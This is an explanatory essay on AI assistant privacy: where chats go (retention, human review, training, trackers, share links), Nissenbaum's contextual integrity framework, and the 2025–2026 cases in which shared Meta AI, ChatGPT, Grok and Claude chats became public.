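# Should AI assistants take account of what users expect about the privacy of their conversations?

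## Where a conversation with an assistant goes

An AI assistant is a product that converses with users in ordinary language, in writing or speech. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI are among the best known. Hundreds of millions of people use such products for homework and recipes, and also for matters they would otherwise take to a doctor or lawyer, or keep to themselves. A conversation usually involves more parties than the user and the assistant, although the screen resembles a messaging app with only those two. Whether an assistant should take account of what its users expect about privacy depends first on where their words go.

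The name "ChatGPT" covers several things. The *model* is the trained system that writes the replies. The app or website supplies the text box, the list of past chats and the settings. The *provider*, here the company OpenAI, runs both and stores the conversations. When a user presses send, the app passes the message to the provider's servers. Software there combines it with the provider's own instructions and the chat so far, and feeds the combined text, called the context window, to the model (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking Conversations*). The model returns a reply and stores nothing itself. The assistant can seem to remember something a week later because the provider kept the text and put it back into the context window.

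The model has very little information about the systems around it. Its context window doesn't show whether the user has switched off training, who else can open the chat, or whose advertising code is running on the page, unless the provider includes those facts.

### Storage, human review and training

Suppose someone with a free account asks an assistant whether a certain anxiety medicine is safe in pregnancy. The provider stores the question by default, and the user can see this because the chat appears in a list at the side of the screen. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), last revised in September, commits the company to removing a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but with wide exceptions. OpenAI may keep material longer for security, fraud or legal reasons, and deleting a chat does not remove text that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account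 for use in training. A Temporary Chat, ChatGPT's version of a browser's incognito window, doesn't appear in the list, but OpenAI can still keep it for up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons.

People also read some chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six US companies and found that Google and OpenAI both allow human reviewers to read chats to improve their models. Google tells users, "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations." King and colleagues also cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material. Companies don't ask users' permission for each chat they review, and users ordinarily get no sign that a reviewer has opened a particular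 one.

In training, the provider runs old chats through the learning process that sets a new model's internal numbers. King and colleagues read 28 documents, most of them in their May 2025 versions, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The table gives their findings. "Retention" is the usual rule for how long a company keeps a chat.

| Provider and assistant | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out | Ordinary retention |
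|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Yes, going by a notice in the chat window | None specified | Indefinite |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, since a change announced in August 2025 | Yes | 30 days after opting out, otherwise five years |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | 18 months; three years for chats a person has reviewed |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | None specified | Indefinite |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | Limited |
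| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Indefinite |

The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. The paper is inconsistent about Google's opt-out, listing a mechanism in its summary table but reporting no clear route in its text. Even where retention is described as "limited", all six companies appear to keep some chats without a time limit, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

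OpenAI has kept its default since then. *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated in March, confirms that the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and that opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, so the question about the medicine is treated differently in an employer's account than in a personal one. Users opt out in their account settings, and nothing in the chat itself marks it as training material. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in the training data. Of the six companies in King and colleagues' study, only Microsoft specified which details it removes from chats, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. Removing those helps, but a detailed account of someone's illness may identify that person even without a name.

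### Memory, advertising and legal demands

Memory carries information from one chat into later ones. Jazlan and colleagues distinguish *saved memories*, which the user has explicitly asked the assistant to keep, from *reference memories*, which the provider's software infers from past chats. Users can read saved memories and delete them one by one. Jazlan and colleagues describe only an on-off switch for the inferred ones. In 2025, King and colleagues found that Microsoft and OpenAI turned on this kind of personalization by default. The information stays with the provider, but it can resurface in a conversation about something else.

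Advertising is a newer use of conversations. OpenAI now shows ads to people on its Free and Go plans. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that the topic of the current conversation determines the ad, without past chats or memories. That is true of only one of the modes in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026). According to Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, generic ads draw on the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device, and OpenAI does not ask for consent to them. Personalised ads also draw on earlier chats, and OpenAI asks for consent to those. Users are not shown what in the conversation led to an ad.

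Legal demands for any one chat are rare, and nothing on the screen shows the user that one has been made. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with authorities or other third parties if the law requires it, if it believes in good faith that the law does, if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms, or if sharing would protect people's safety. A subpoena can also keep a chat in storage after the user has deleted it. The administrators of a business account can open its members' chats, and a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern.

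### Share links and indexing

Users can also pass a chat on themselves through a share link, which normally exists only when they ask for one. When the user presses the share button, the provider puts a copy of the conversation at its own web address, and anyone who has the address can read the copy. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that shared chats opened without a login on all nine services in a September 2026 study. A friend who receives the link can forward it, and the provider cannot tell the friend from a stranger.

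Once a search engine indexes the page, strangers can find it without receiving the link. Search engines run programs that follow links across the web, copy the pages they reach and list them by their words. A site's owner can mark pages to be left out of the list. Otherwise, if the address of a shared chat appears somewhere such a program visits, the chat can come up in a search for a phrase it contains. Withdrawing the link later closes the page but does not remove copies that others have made. King and colleagues note that OpenAI once opened some shared chats to search engines and dropped the feature after a public backlash, and that Amazon did the same with shared Nova chats, without the user's name. *Chatbot Confessions*, an analysis of private data in shared conversations, calls for clearer education about how long such links last and how easy they are to find.

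Not every chat stays private until someone shares it. Cornelißen reports that anyone could read Grok conversations through their links unless the user turned this off, and that Perplexity made chats public by default for people without an account. The researchers planted test links inside Grok conversations and counted 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days.

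### Tracking code on the page

Users are least likely to notice the data that leaves through the website around the chat. Like most commercial sites, chat sites contain small programs from other companies, such as advertising tags from Google or Meta, or Microsoft Clarity, which records what a visitor sees so that the site's owner can replay the visit. These programs send data from the user's browser to those companies.

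The largest measurement so far is *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 42 platforms, 25 of them general and 17 built for education, health or legal questions. Between 6 and 20 May 2026, the researchers opened free accounts from the eastern United States, accepted all cookies, typed in one harmless and one sensitive question, and recorded everything the browser sent out. Twenty-one platforms passed the title of the conversation to a third-party tracker. Nine passed on the user's exact prompt, including, on health sites, a test message about anxiety and lost sleep.

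After the first message, most assistants generate a short summary as the chat's name. The site also uses that name as the title of the web page, which appears on the browser tab, and the title leaks because tracking code collects it. Such code has collected page titles for years, since on a shop's website a title such as "Men's Running Shoes" is useful to an advertiser and reveals little about the shopper. On a chat site, the same code collects a summary of the medical question. Bekos and colleagues checked when nine of the platforms sent data to trackers. Six sent something as soon as the user submitted the prompt, and all nine sent the title when the user went back to an earlier chat. You.com put the prompt itself into the page's address, where any tracker that reads addresses would collect it.

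A title alone is only loosely tied to a person, but 19 of the 21 platforms also sent the user's email address to some tracker, often hashed (turned into a scrambled code). Hashing does little to hide the address, because any company that already has it can compute the same code and match the two. At 15 of the platforms, a single company received both the address and the content of the chat.

The researchers accepted every cookie, used each platform from one place, and gave a little-known site the same weight as ChatGPT, so "half of platforms" does not mean half of users. ChatGPT and Grok were among the 21, but both had removed the trackers in question before the paper came out. Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI were not on the list.

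The April study, by Jazlan and colleagues, tested 20 popular assistants with a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen sent data to at least one third party. Fifteen disclosed the chat's address or identifying number, and three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent Microsoft Clarity readable text from both sides of the conversation. Claude does appear in these results, because a keyword from the prompt reached Intercom, the company behind its customer-support widget. Bekos and colleagues looked for whole titles and prompts, some weeks later, which may explain the difference. The results for private modes were more encouraging. On the seven assistants that offered one, Jazlan and colleagues saw no content or identity reach a third party in a private chat, although the notices for these modes mostly cover storage, training and personalization and hardly mention tracking.

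In the September study, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested nine large services in the browser and eight of their Android apps. According to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, they typed health questions in Spain in May 2026 and varied the cookie choice and the type of account from run to run. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. After the researchers refused cookies, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. Refusal did make a difference at some providers. On Claude, according to Cornelißen, it stopped the forwarding of user events to eleven advertising platforms. Paying for an account brought no clear improvement.

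Oliveira and colleagues found an advertising or tracking service on all nine sites, including Gemini and Meta AI, whereas Jazlan and colleagues found no third party on either of those two. The teams defined "third party" differently. When Gemini sends data to Google Analytics, Jazlan and colleagues treat the data as staying within Google, while Oliveira and colleagues count it as third-party tracking. Both definitions are defensible, though someone who believes that a chat stays inside Gemini would probably prefer the second. All three teams recorded what left a browser or a phone, so they establish what tracking companies received, but what those companies then did with it is unknown.

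Users can see hardly any of this on the screen. Aniketh Girish, who co-wrote the September study, said in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) that there is "nothing visible in the interface that would tell them". Jazlan and colleagues checked all 20 providers' policies. Every provider disclosed some collection for purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight did not name the companies that the researchers saw receiving data. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named several companies but left out Clarity, the one that was receiving the text of the conversation. In August 2026, OpenAI added a note about third-party trackers to its policy. That same month, it argued in court that a user had consented to such data sharing by accepting its terms and privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

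That argument assumes that users learn about these flows from the documents, but King and colleagues had to consult six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone. Does what users believe happens to their words match what actually happens? If not, should they be told in the provider's policies, on the app's screen, or by the assistant during the conversation?

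## What a privacy expectation is, and how contextual integrity judges it

When a user complains that she expected a chat to stay private, she may mean that she thought nobody else would see it, which is a prediction, or that nobody else ought to have seen it, which is an appeal to a norm. The word "expectation" covers both, and it is easy to confuse them.

Suppose a provider adds a line to its sign-up page saying that it may publish users' conversations. A user who reads the line no longer predicts that her chats will stay private. If her question about anxiety medicine in pregnancy then appears on a public page, she can't claim to be surprised, but the notice doesn't make publishing it right. Similarly, a clinic would wrong its patients by having the receptionist read their diagnoses aloud in the waiting room, even if a sign warned them that this would happen.

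Conversely, a patient with a contagious disease may assume that her doctor will tell no one. If the doctor then reports the case to a public health office, her prediction was wrong, but most people would think the report proper.

An assistant that tells a user where her words go can correct a false prediction, but telling her does not make an improper practice acceptable.

### The legal version, and a circle

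The reasonable expectation of privacy in US law mixes prediction and norm. Under the courts' test, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, the government can conduct a search, in the constitutional sense, by violating a "subjective expectation of privacy that society recognizes as reasonable". The subjective half is close to a prediction, and society's recognition is close to a norm. The test limits only the government, so it would not stop a provider from passing every chat to advertisers.

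Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank. The Congressional Research Service noted in May 2026 that the protection of chat histories held by AI companies may depend largely on how far the doctrine reaches. In June the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Chatrie v. United States*, which builds on a 2018 ruling about digital privacy, according to the National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026). Police had used location data from Google to place a suspect at a robbery. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search. It rejected the argument that a user who lets Google collect his location has given up any expectation of privacy in it, according to the legal directory Best Lawyers. Users of AI assistants also give their chats to a company, though the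 case did not concern chats.

One weakness of this kind of test is that a company can write down what its users should expect. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to work on his defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer out of court, did not cover this material. One of his reasons was Anthropic's privacy policy, which he said "clearly puts Claude's users on notice" that the company may disclose their data. According to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026), he concluded that Heppner could have had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

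Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, accept the outcome because Claude is not a lawyer, but they reject the reasoning based on its terms. They point out that few users read such terms and none negotiates them. They also cite courts that ruled the other way. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that Google's terms of service did not remove a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government.

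Their objection applies well beyond privilege. If a notice settles what people may reasonably expect, a provider can remove any expectation by announcing that it won't meet it, and no announced practice can wrong anyone. That reasoning is circular, so a notice has to be judged by a standard that the company issuing it did not write.

### Norms that belong to a context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed such a standard in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She began with the problem of surveillance in public places, by means such as closed-circuit television and shoppers' loyalty cards. The leading theories of privacy gave little basis for objecting to it, since the people under surveillance were already in view, yet many people felt that something was wrong. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different spheres of life have different rules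 for distributing goods. She argued that information has such rules too, and that whoever gathers it or passes it on should follow the norms of the context it belongs to.

A context here is a social domain, such as health care, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. It isn't the same as a place, because one place can belong to more than one context. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) point out in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that a teaching hospital belongs to both education and medicine.

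In her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum described each information flow by five parameters. The *sender* passes the information on, the *recipient* gets it, and the *subject* is the person it is about. The *type of information* might be a diagnosis, a salary or a vote. The *transmission principle* is the condition under which the information passes. Someone who tells a friend that she is pregnant and asks him to keep it to himself has set a transmission principle of secrecy. Other principles include consent, payment, legal compulsion and reciprocity, and Nissenbaum thinks the full list is probably infinite.

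People tend to overlook the transmission principle. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the example of a video camera in a public place. People can see a passer-by looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through the camera. The camera therefore removes reciprocity, even though its defenders can say that any passer-by could have seen the same information about the same people.

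Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five parameters. In two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin, descriptions that left one out proved ambiguous, so people reading the same words could be judging different practices. The question "Is it all right for an AI company to share health data?" is ambiguous in this way. Later surveys, including *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), have applied the parameters to chatbots.

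### Privacy without secrecy or control

Two older definitions compete with this one. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison defines privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person, and the philosopher Charles Fried defines it as the control people have over information about themselves. Shmatikov quotes both in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, lecture slides on the 2004 article. Nissenbaum rejects both as accounts of the right to privacy, in a passage of the 2010 book that appears on a page of Internet2, a US research-network consortium.

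In Nissenbaum's view, a patient who describes a symptom to her doctor gives up some secrecy but no privacy, because medicine needs that flow of information and its norms allow it. By the same reasoning, a user who asks an assistant a medical question isn't trading privacy for usefulness, since the assistant can't answer without receiving the question. The provider's later use of the question is a separate flow and needs its own judgement.

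The control view is harder to reject because consent often matters. Nissenbaum treats consent as one transmission principle among many. Tax authorities, for example, require people to report their earnings without asking for consent, and few would call that a violation of privacy. The control view also leads naturally to the usual practice online, where a company publishes a policy and treats continued use as agreement. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, calls the problem with this practice the transparency paradox. A notice that covers every flow is too long and intricate to understand, and a short one leaves out details that would have affected the user's choice.

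Patients sign consent forms that they only half understand. In her view, this works because they trust the safeguards behind the form, such as doctors' training, licensing and professional codes. People reading an online notice have only the notice to rely on.

### Judging a new practice

The book gives nine steps for judging a new practice, which Kumar and colleagues set out with guidance for researchers. The first four are descriptive: the evaluator states what the practice does with information, places it in a context, names the people involved and identifies the transmission principles. In the fifth step, the evaluator finds the context's entrenched norms, which people there already share, and notes where the practice departs from them. In the sixth, the evaluator provisionally counts a departure as a violation. The seventh and eighth steps test that judgment, first against moral and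 political considerations such as freedom, fairness and power, and then by asking what those considerations mean for the purposes of the context. In the ninth, the evaluator recommends for or against the practice.

Nissenbaum presumes that entrenched norms reflect "a settled accommodation" among many interests, so anyone who wants to replace them has to show that the new practice does better. The purposes of the context can decide whether information should be kept private or shared. Patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, so medical confidentiality protects public health as well as the patient. Protecting public health can also justify telling health officials about an infection against the patient's wishes.

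This avoids the circularity when a provider changes a practice abruptly and points to a notice, because the evaluator compares the practice with the existing norm, and the notice doesn't change that norm. Slow change is harder to handle. If companies make an information flow routine over ten years, people may come to accept it, and the former departure becomes the entrenched norm.

Nissenbaum is aware that entrenched practices may simply suit the powerful. Her definition requires *legitimate* norms, and she hopes that evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention". But *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, now offers a short version of the procedure that evaluates a flow only if it doesn't match the existing norm or no norm covers it. Someone using this version would accept a flow that matches an eroded norm without asking whether the norm should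 be kept.

### A symptom, an employer and a link

A woman asks an assistant about a tremor in her right hand. She names the warehouse where she drives a forklift and asks whether the vibration could be the cause. The answer worries her, so she creates a share link and sends it to her husband.

In this flow she is both sender and subject, and her husband is the recipient. The information is a symptom and her employer's name. She sends it in confidence, and doing so breaks no norm of marriage or medicine. The table changes one parameter at a time, as far as possible.

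| Parameter | What happened | A change that breaks no norm | A change that breaks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | Her sister, whom she asked to tell him | The provider, on its own initiative |
| Recipient | Her husband | Her doctor | Her manager, after a slip in the address line |
| Subject | The woman | The couple's small child | A colleague who told her about his tremor in confidence |
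| Type of information | A symptom and her employer's name | Her shift times | How she means to vote as a juror in a trial still under way |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | In confidence, but he may ask his mother, a nurse | Open to anyone who has the address |

The parameters depend on each other more than the table suggests. If the provider sends the transcript to her husband unasked, the sender changes, and so does a condition, because she no longer decides whether to tell him. Her manager can sometimes be an appropriate recipient too, since workplace norms allow her to report the tremor as a work injury if she chooses. The misdirected link gives the manager the same facts without her choosing to share them, along with whatever else she typed while she was frightened.

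The juror's case shows how contextual integrity differs from the control view. She wants to tell the man she trusts most how she intends to vote. On the control view, she may do so because the information is about her. But telling him would violate contextual integrity, because courts tell jurors not to discuss a case at home and a fair trial depends on that rule.

Her employer's name falls under type of information, and it makes her easier to identify. A stranger who read the transcript without it would learn only that somebody has a tremor, but a colleague who read it with the warehouse and the forklift included could probably work out that the tremor was hers.

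The last row describes an ordinary share link, though the woman believes she is telling her husband in confidence. The link seems to break a norm even if only he opens it. The camera example suggests this, since there the changed condition is itself the departure from the norm, whether or not anyone misuses the footage. One could argue instead that no norm is broken until the information reaches the wrong person. If a search engine indexes the page, the recipient also changes, from her husband to anyone who searches for the warehouse by name, even if he has kept her confidence.

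The norm behind all of these judgements comes from marriage, an old institution. But the woman had already given the same facts to the provider before she pressed the share button, and it is much less clear which norm covers that flow.

### An assistant with many roles

A person can use the same assistant as a search engine, a colleague and a confidant. The woman with the tremor might consult it as she would a medical encyclopedia, have it draft a note to her manager, and then write that she is afraid of ending up like her father. People already have different norms for reference books, colleagues and confidants, but nothing on the screen marks when she moves from one to another. If contextual integrity works by comparing a flow of information with the established norm of its context, it seems to have no established norm to compare this flow with.

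Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) write in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that developers used to build a system for one application and could choose privacy safeguards to suit it. Now a single system corrects grammar and gives medical guidance. Of the 31 papers they read on protecting what users type, over three-quarters proposed methods meant for every use. All eleven publicly available tools they examined were for general chatbot use. They think a single framework for all uses will mislead people about how safe they are, and recommend deploying models for particular applications instead.

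That is a good case against one privacy rule for everything an assistant does, but a particular exchange may still have a norm. Nissenbaum made a similar point about the internet in 2011. She argued that the internet is not a context of its own, and that a customer who banks online is still banking, so the rules of banking should still apply. By the same reasoning, an assistant is a medium through which people do many familiar things.

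The comparison is limited because a bank's website is run by a bank, which has a bank's legal duties, whereas the company behind a general assistant does not become a clinic just because someone asks it about a tremor. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *AirGapAgent*, where they designed an assistant that decides for itself which of a user's details to pass to, say, a restaurant. They called defining privacy norms an open problem and instead gave their system simple instructions, such as to share whatever helps with the task.

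Some flows may have no settled norm. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call this a lacuna and say it calls for an evaluation, much as a breach does. Zimmer (2018), in an earlier guide to the steps, counts incomplete norms as a possible sign that a practice violates contextual integrity. On either account, a provider can't take the absence of a norm as permission. The evaluator still needs a standard, and Nissenbaum's writings offer two ways to proceed.

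#### Borrowing from the nearest human role

One way is to find the closest older activity and borrow its norm. Nissenbaum matches activities by function more than by appearance. Typing into a search box doesn't look much like browsing a library catalogue, but people do both to find things out, so she concludes that search histories deserve strict confidentiality and perhaps prompt deletion, as is the practice in many public libraries. The question about the tremor would likewise be treated like a question to a nurse, who doesn't pass such questions to advertisers.

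Heppner's case is a hard test for this method because Claude's role can be compared to several things. Curl and Kshirsagar compare his use of it to a web search and to a talk with a knowledgeable friend, neither of which would be privileged. For confidentiality, though, they prefer the comparison with cloud storage, where law firms keep privileged files without giving up protection. They also point out that the judge treats Claude as a software tool in one part of the opinion and as a third party who hears secrets in another. Each comparison has some merit, and the choice among them largely determines the answer.

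Institutions also enforce the norms of human roles. A nurse who breaches confidentiality can lose their licence, but a provider whose assistant sounds like a nurse has no such licence to lose. Applying the nurse's norm to the provider sets a standard for how it ought to behave, but gives the user no assurance that it will.

Even so, the method is more useful for privacy than for privilege. A court can make a friend testify about a conversation, but it would still be wrong for the friend to forward it to strangers.

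#### Working back from the purpose

When an activity has no clear precedent, Nissenbaum suggests asking what it is for and which information flows would serve that purpose. Her example is a politician's website where citizens can respond. Visitors who think the campaign is recording them and may trade on their views will be guarded, so tracking undermines the frank discussion the site is supposed to encourage. In 2019 Nissenbaum added that this kind of evaluation doesn't require an older practice for comparison.

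In the tremor case, the purpose is to find out whether the woman should see a doctor. She has to mention the forklift to get a good answer. If she thinks her employer might read the chat, she may leave the forklift out. That is a reason for confidentiality whether the assistant is more like a nurse or more like an encyclopedia.

Training is harder to judge. A provider could argue that learning from thousands of chats about tremors will improve its answers for the next person with one, so training serves the same purpose as the original question, and that public health reporting already overrides a patient's wishes for the good of others. This argument is serious, but health officials need to know who is infected, while training a model hardly requires the name of the warehouse. The provider would have to show that it can get the benefit from chats without such details, and that the gain outweighs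 the candour lost once users learn of the practice. Outsiders can check very little of this. They can use the purpose to identify which facts matter, but only people who have those facts can reach a verdict.

Someone also has to say what the purpose is, and a provider funded by advertising may describe the whole exchange as commerce. It can do so because "context" can mean a platform, an industry, a business model or a social domain. Kumar and colleagues note that contextual integrity uses the last of these. The ambiguity had become a matter of policy by 2012, when the Obama White House included respect for context in a proposed Privacy Bill of Rights. Nissenbaum's *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* starts from that proposal. If the context were the business model, the provider's own terms would define the norm, and the reasoning would again be circular, as in the Heppner ruling.

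Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, answers that how a service is funded doesn't determine which standards apply to it. Patients pay private doctors and still hold them to the standards of medicine. An assistant that invites medical questions should be held to those standards too, however its provider earns its income.

Uncertainty about the assistant's role also matters more for some information flows than for others. A librarian, a nurse, a colleague and a friend would differ over whether to keep notes, whom to consult, and how much to learn from one person's trouble to help the next. These questions correspond to storage, human review and training, where the right norm for an assistant is still in dispute. But none of the four would put the woman's account of her tremor where strangers could find it, or give it to her employer without asking her.

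## Conversations that became public

In 2025 and again in 2026, strangers came across people's conversations with AI assistants. Chats with Meta AI appeared on a public feed, and chats with ChatGPT, Grok and Claude appeared in search results. By most accounts, the users had pressed a button to share the chat, and nobody had broken into the companies' systems. The companies differed in where the share button sent the chat and how much they told users beforehand.

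### Meta AI's Discover feed

Meta launched a separate app for its assistant in late April 2025. The app's Discover tab was a feed of other people's conversations that any user could scroll through. Users posted chats to the feed with the Share button. According to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025), posting took two steps and came with a small disclaimer, yet many users seemed to think that the button saved the conversation privately.

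That is an understandable thing to think, because on most phones a Share button opens a menu where the user picks a recipient, often with an option to save a copy. The main evidence that people made this mistake is what they posted. An X user listed confessions of affairs, medical questions, legal dilemmas and tax records among the posts, and Android Authority's reporter saw similar ones within minutes of signing up. The feed also included one person's attempt to get the assistant to delete a phone number.

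Users of the Meta AI app probably made their chats public by pressing Share, although CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts, Including Those With Personal Information* reports that the app drew on everyone's chats unless they opted out. The same article says that Meta's later warning appears after users tap the Share button, and a warning there would make little sense if the app posted chats without that tap.

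The feed often revealed who was talking. People sign in with an Instagram or Facebook account, and 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* reports that almost all of the chats could easily be tied to real people. CPO Magazine mentions audio recordings, some apparently of children, and material for a court case that named the participants. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google also indexed the Meta chats.

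Meta responded with a warning screen. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures by early July, asked the company for four things: an unmistakable sign that a chat was about to become public, clearer wording at the moment of sharing, the standard phone share menu, and a notice to everyone who had already posted, explaining how to delete the post. By the foundation's account, Meta got in touch and "briefly" made a warning mandatory, a change the foundation wanted it to make permanent. CPO Magazine describes what is probably the same screen. After the user tapped Share, it warned that the material could become public and asked the user to press a button labelled "Post to feed", which is much clearer than "Share".

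In terms of contextual integrity, the recipient changed. A user who thinks "Share" means "save" expects to keep the chat for herself, but the feed shows it to anyone with the app. If the woman with the tremor had pressed the button to save the answer for her doctor, she would have published it under her Facebook profile. The type of information would have changed too, because the profile would have attached her name to a chat in which she may never have typed it.

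### ChatGPT's search option

ChatGPT's share links could appear in search results only if users made them discoverable, and OpenAI warned users not to share sensitive information, Fast Company reported when it broke the story on 30 July 2025. The checkbox for this was in the sharing window. AI Productivity's *4,500+ ChatGPT Conversations Were Publicly Searchable on Google* gives its label as "Make this chat discoverable", and a small caption explained that the chat could appear in search results.

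Thousands of people ticked the box. Some presumably wanted readers, since OpenAI's stated aim was to help people find useful conversations. Others may have wanted only to send a chat to friends or family. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) traces this concern to the Fast Company story. "Discoverable" was a poor choice of word for these users. Someone making a link for her husband wants him to be able to find the chat, and she could tick the box for that reason if she didn't read the caption.

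The indexed chats included accounts of addiction, physical abuse and serious mental health problems, according to the Fast Company report excerpted in beSpacific's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* ChatGPT didn't display users' names, but some people had typed enough about themselves to be recognisable.

The first count found about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google search results. Belanger (2025), in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, noted that these were probably only a sample. Reporters at 404 Media soon raised the figure to nearly 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says your leaked Claude chats are working as intended*. The larger set contained confidential business contracts and a non-disclosure agreement for an OpenAI employee, CPO Magazine reported. A researcher also found more than 130,000 chatbot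 conversations in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*.

OpenAI first defended the design and called the labelling "sufficiently clear", according to Morris, but it withdrew the option within two days of the Fast Company story. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". In the full statement, which Goodwin reprints in *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*, he also pointed out that users had opted in twice, by choosing a chat and then ticking the box. OpenAI said it was working with search engines to remove the pages. Ars Technica cautioned that chats might disappear from Google sooner than from other search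 engines, and quoted the ethicist Carissa Véliz, who objected that technology companies use the public "as guinea pigs" and wait to see whether anyone complains.

Here too, the recipients changed, from people who had the link to anyone who searched. But the user made this change herself, by ticking a box in a window that mentioned search engines. Whether that amounted to consent depends on what she believed the box did, and we can't determine that from the exposed chats alone.

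### Grok's share button

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave Grok's users no warning. When a user pressed Share, Grok created a web address for the chat and left the page open to search engines, without a disclaimer or a box to tick, as Martin (2025), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations*, reported on 20 August.

People used the button to send a chat to someone else or to their own email address. Martin reached two of them. One, an AI researcher, had sent his team a summary of his blog posts and learned from Martin that Google had indexed it. The other, a journalist, hadn't known that sharing would make his prompt searchable. Two people are a small sample, but they said outright what they had believed, whereas readers of Meta's feed have to infer the mistake from what people posted.

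Google estimated that it had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. They included medical and psychological questions and at least one password, and on some pages readers could open images, spreadsheets and documents that the user had uploaded. The figure is an estimate of pages, so it doesn't give the number of people exposed. Some pages were public on purpose, because marketers had begun to publish Grok chats that mentioned their businesses, hoping to rise in Google's rankings. Martin thinks that safety testers probably wrote some of the chats asking how to make drugs or bombs.

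Even allowing for that, the total is about 80 times the first ChatGPT count and nearly four times the later one, although Grok had far fewer users. The likely explanation is that Grok opened every shared chat to search engines by default, while ChatGPT made a shared chat searchable only if the user ticked a box.

xAI did not respond to questions from Martin. Three weeks earlier, when OpenAI withdrew its search option, Grok's account on X had claimed that Grok had no such sharing feature, and Musk had replied "Grok ftw", meaning "for the win". Yet users on X had been warning since January that Google was indexing Grok chats. In September 2025, MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* stated that xAI had since deleted the feature. If so, the deletion didn't last, because by September 2026 anyone could again read Grok conversations through their links unless the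 user had turned this off, as Cornelißen reported.

Grok's users shared chats with particular people, and the company published them. The transmission principle changed first, and the recipients changed with it. On Grok, a colleague could have found the tremor chat even if neither the woman nor her husband had posted the link.

### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Shared Claude chats appeared in search results twice. In September 2025, Anthropic did not warn users that sharing could make a chat public, according to *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* (Martin, 2025). *A Whole Bunch of People's Claude Chats Are Publicly Accessible Online* (Dupré, 2026) observed that by July 2026 the sharing window described the link as "public" and viewable by "anyone with the link", but still didn't mention search engines. Anthropic's help page, *Share and unshare chats*, didn't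 mention them either.

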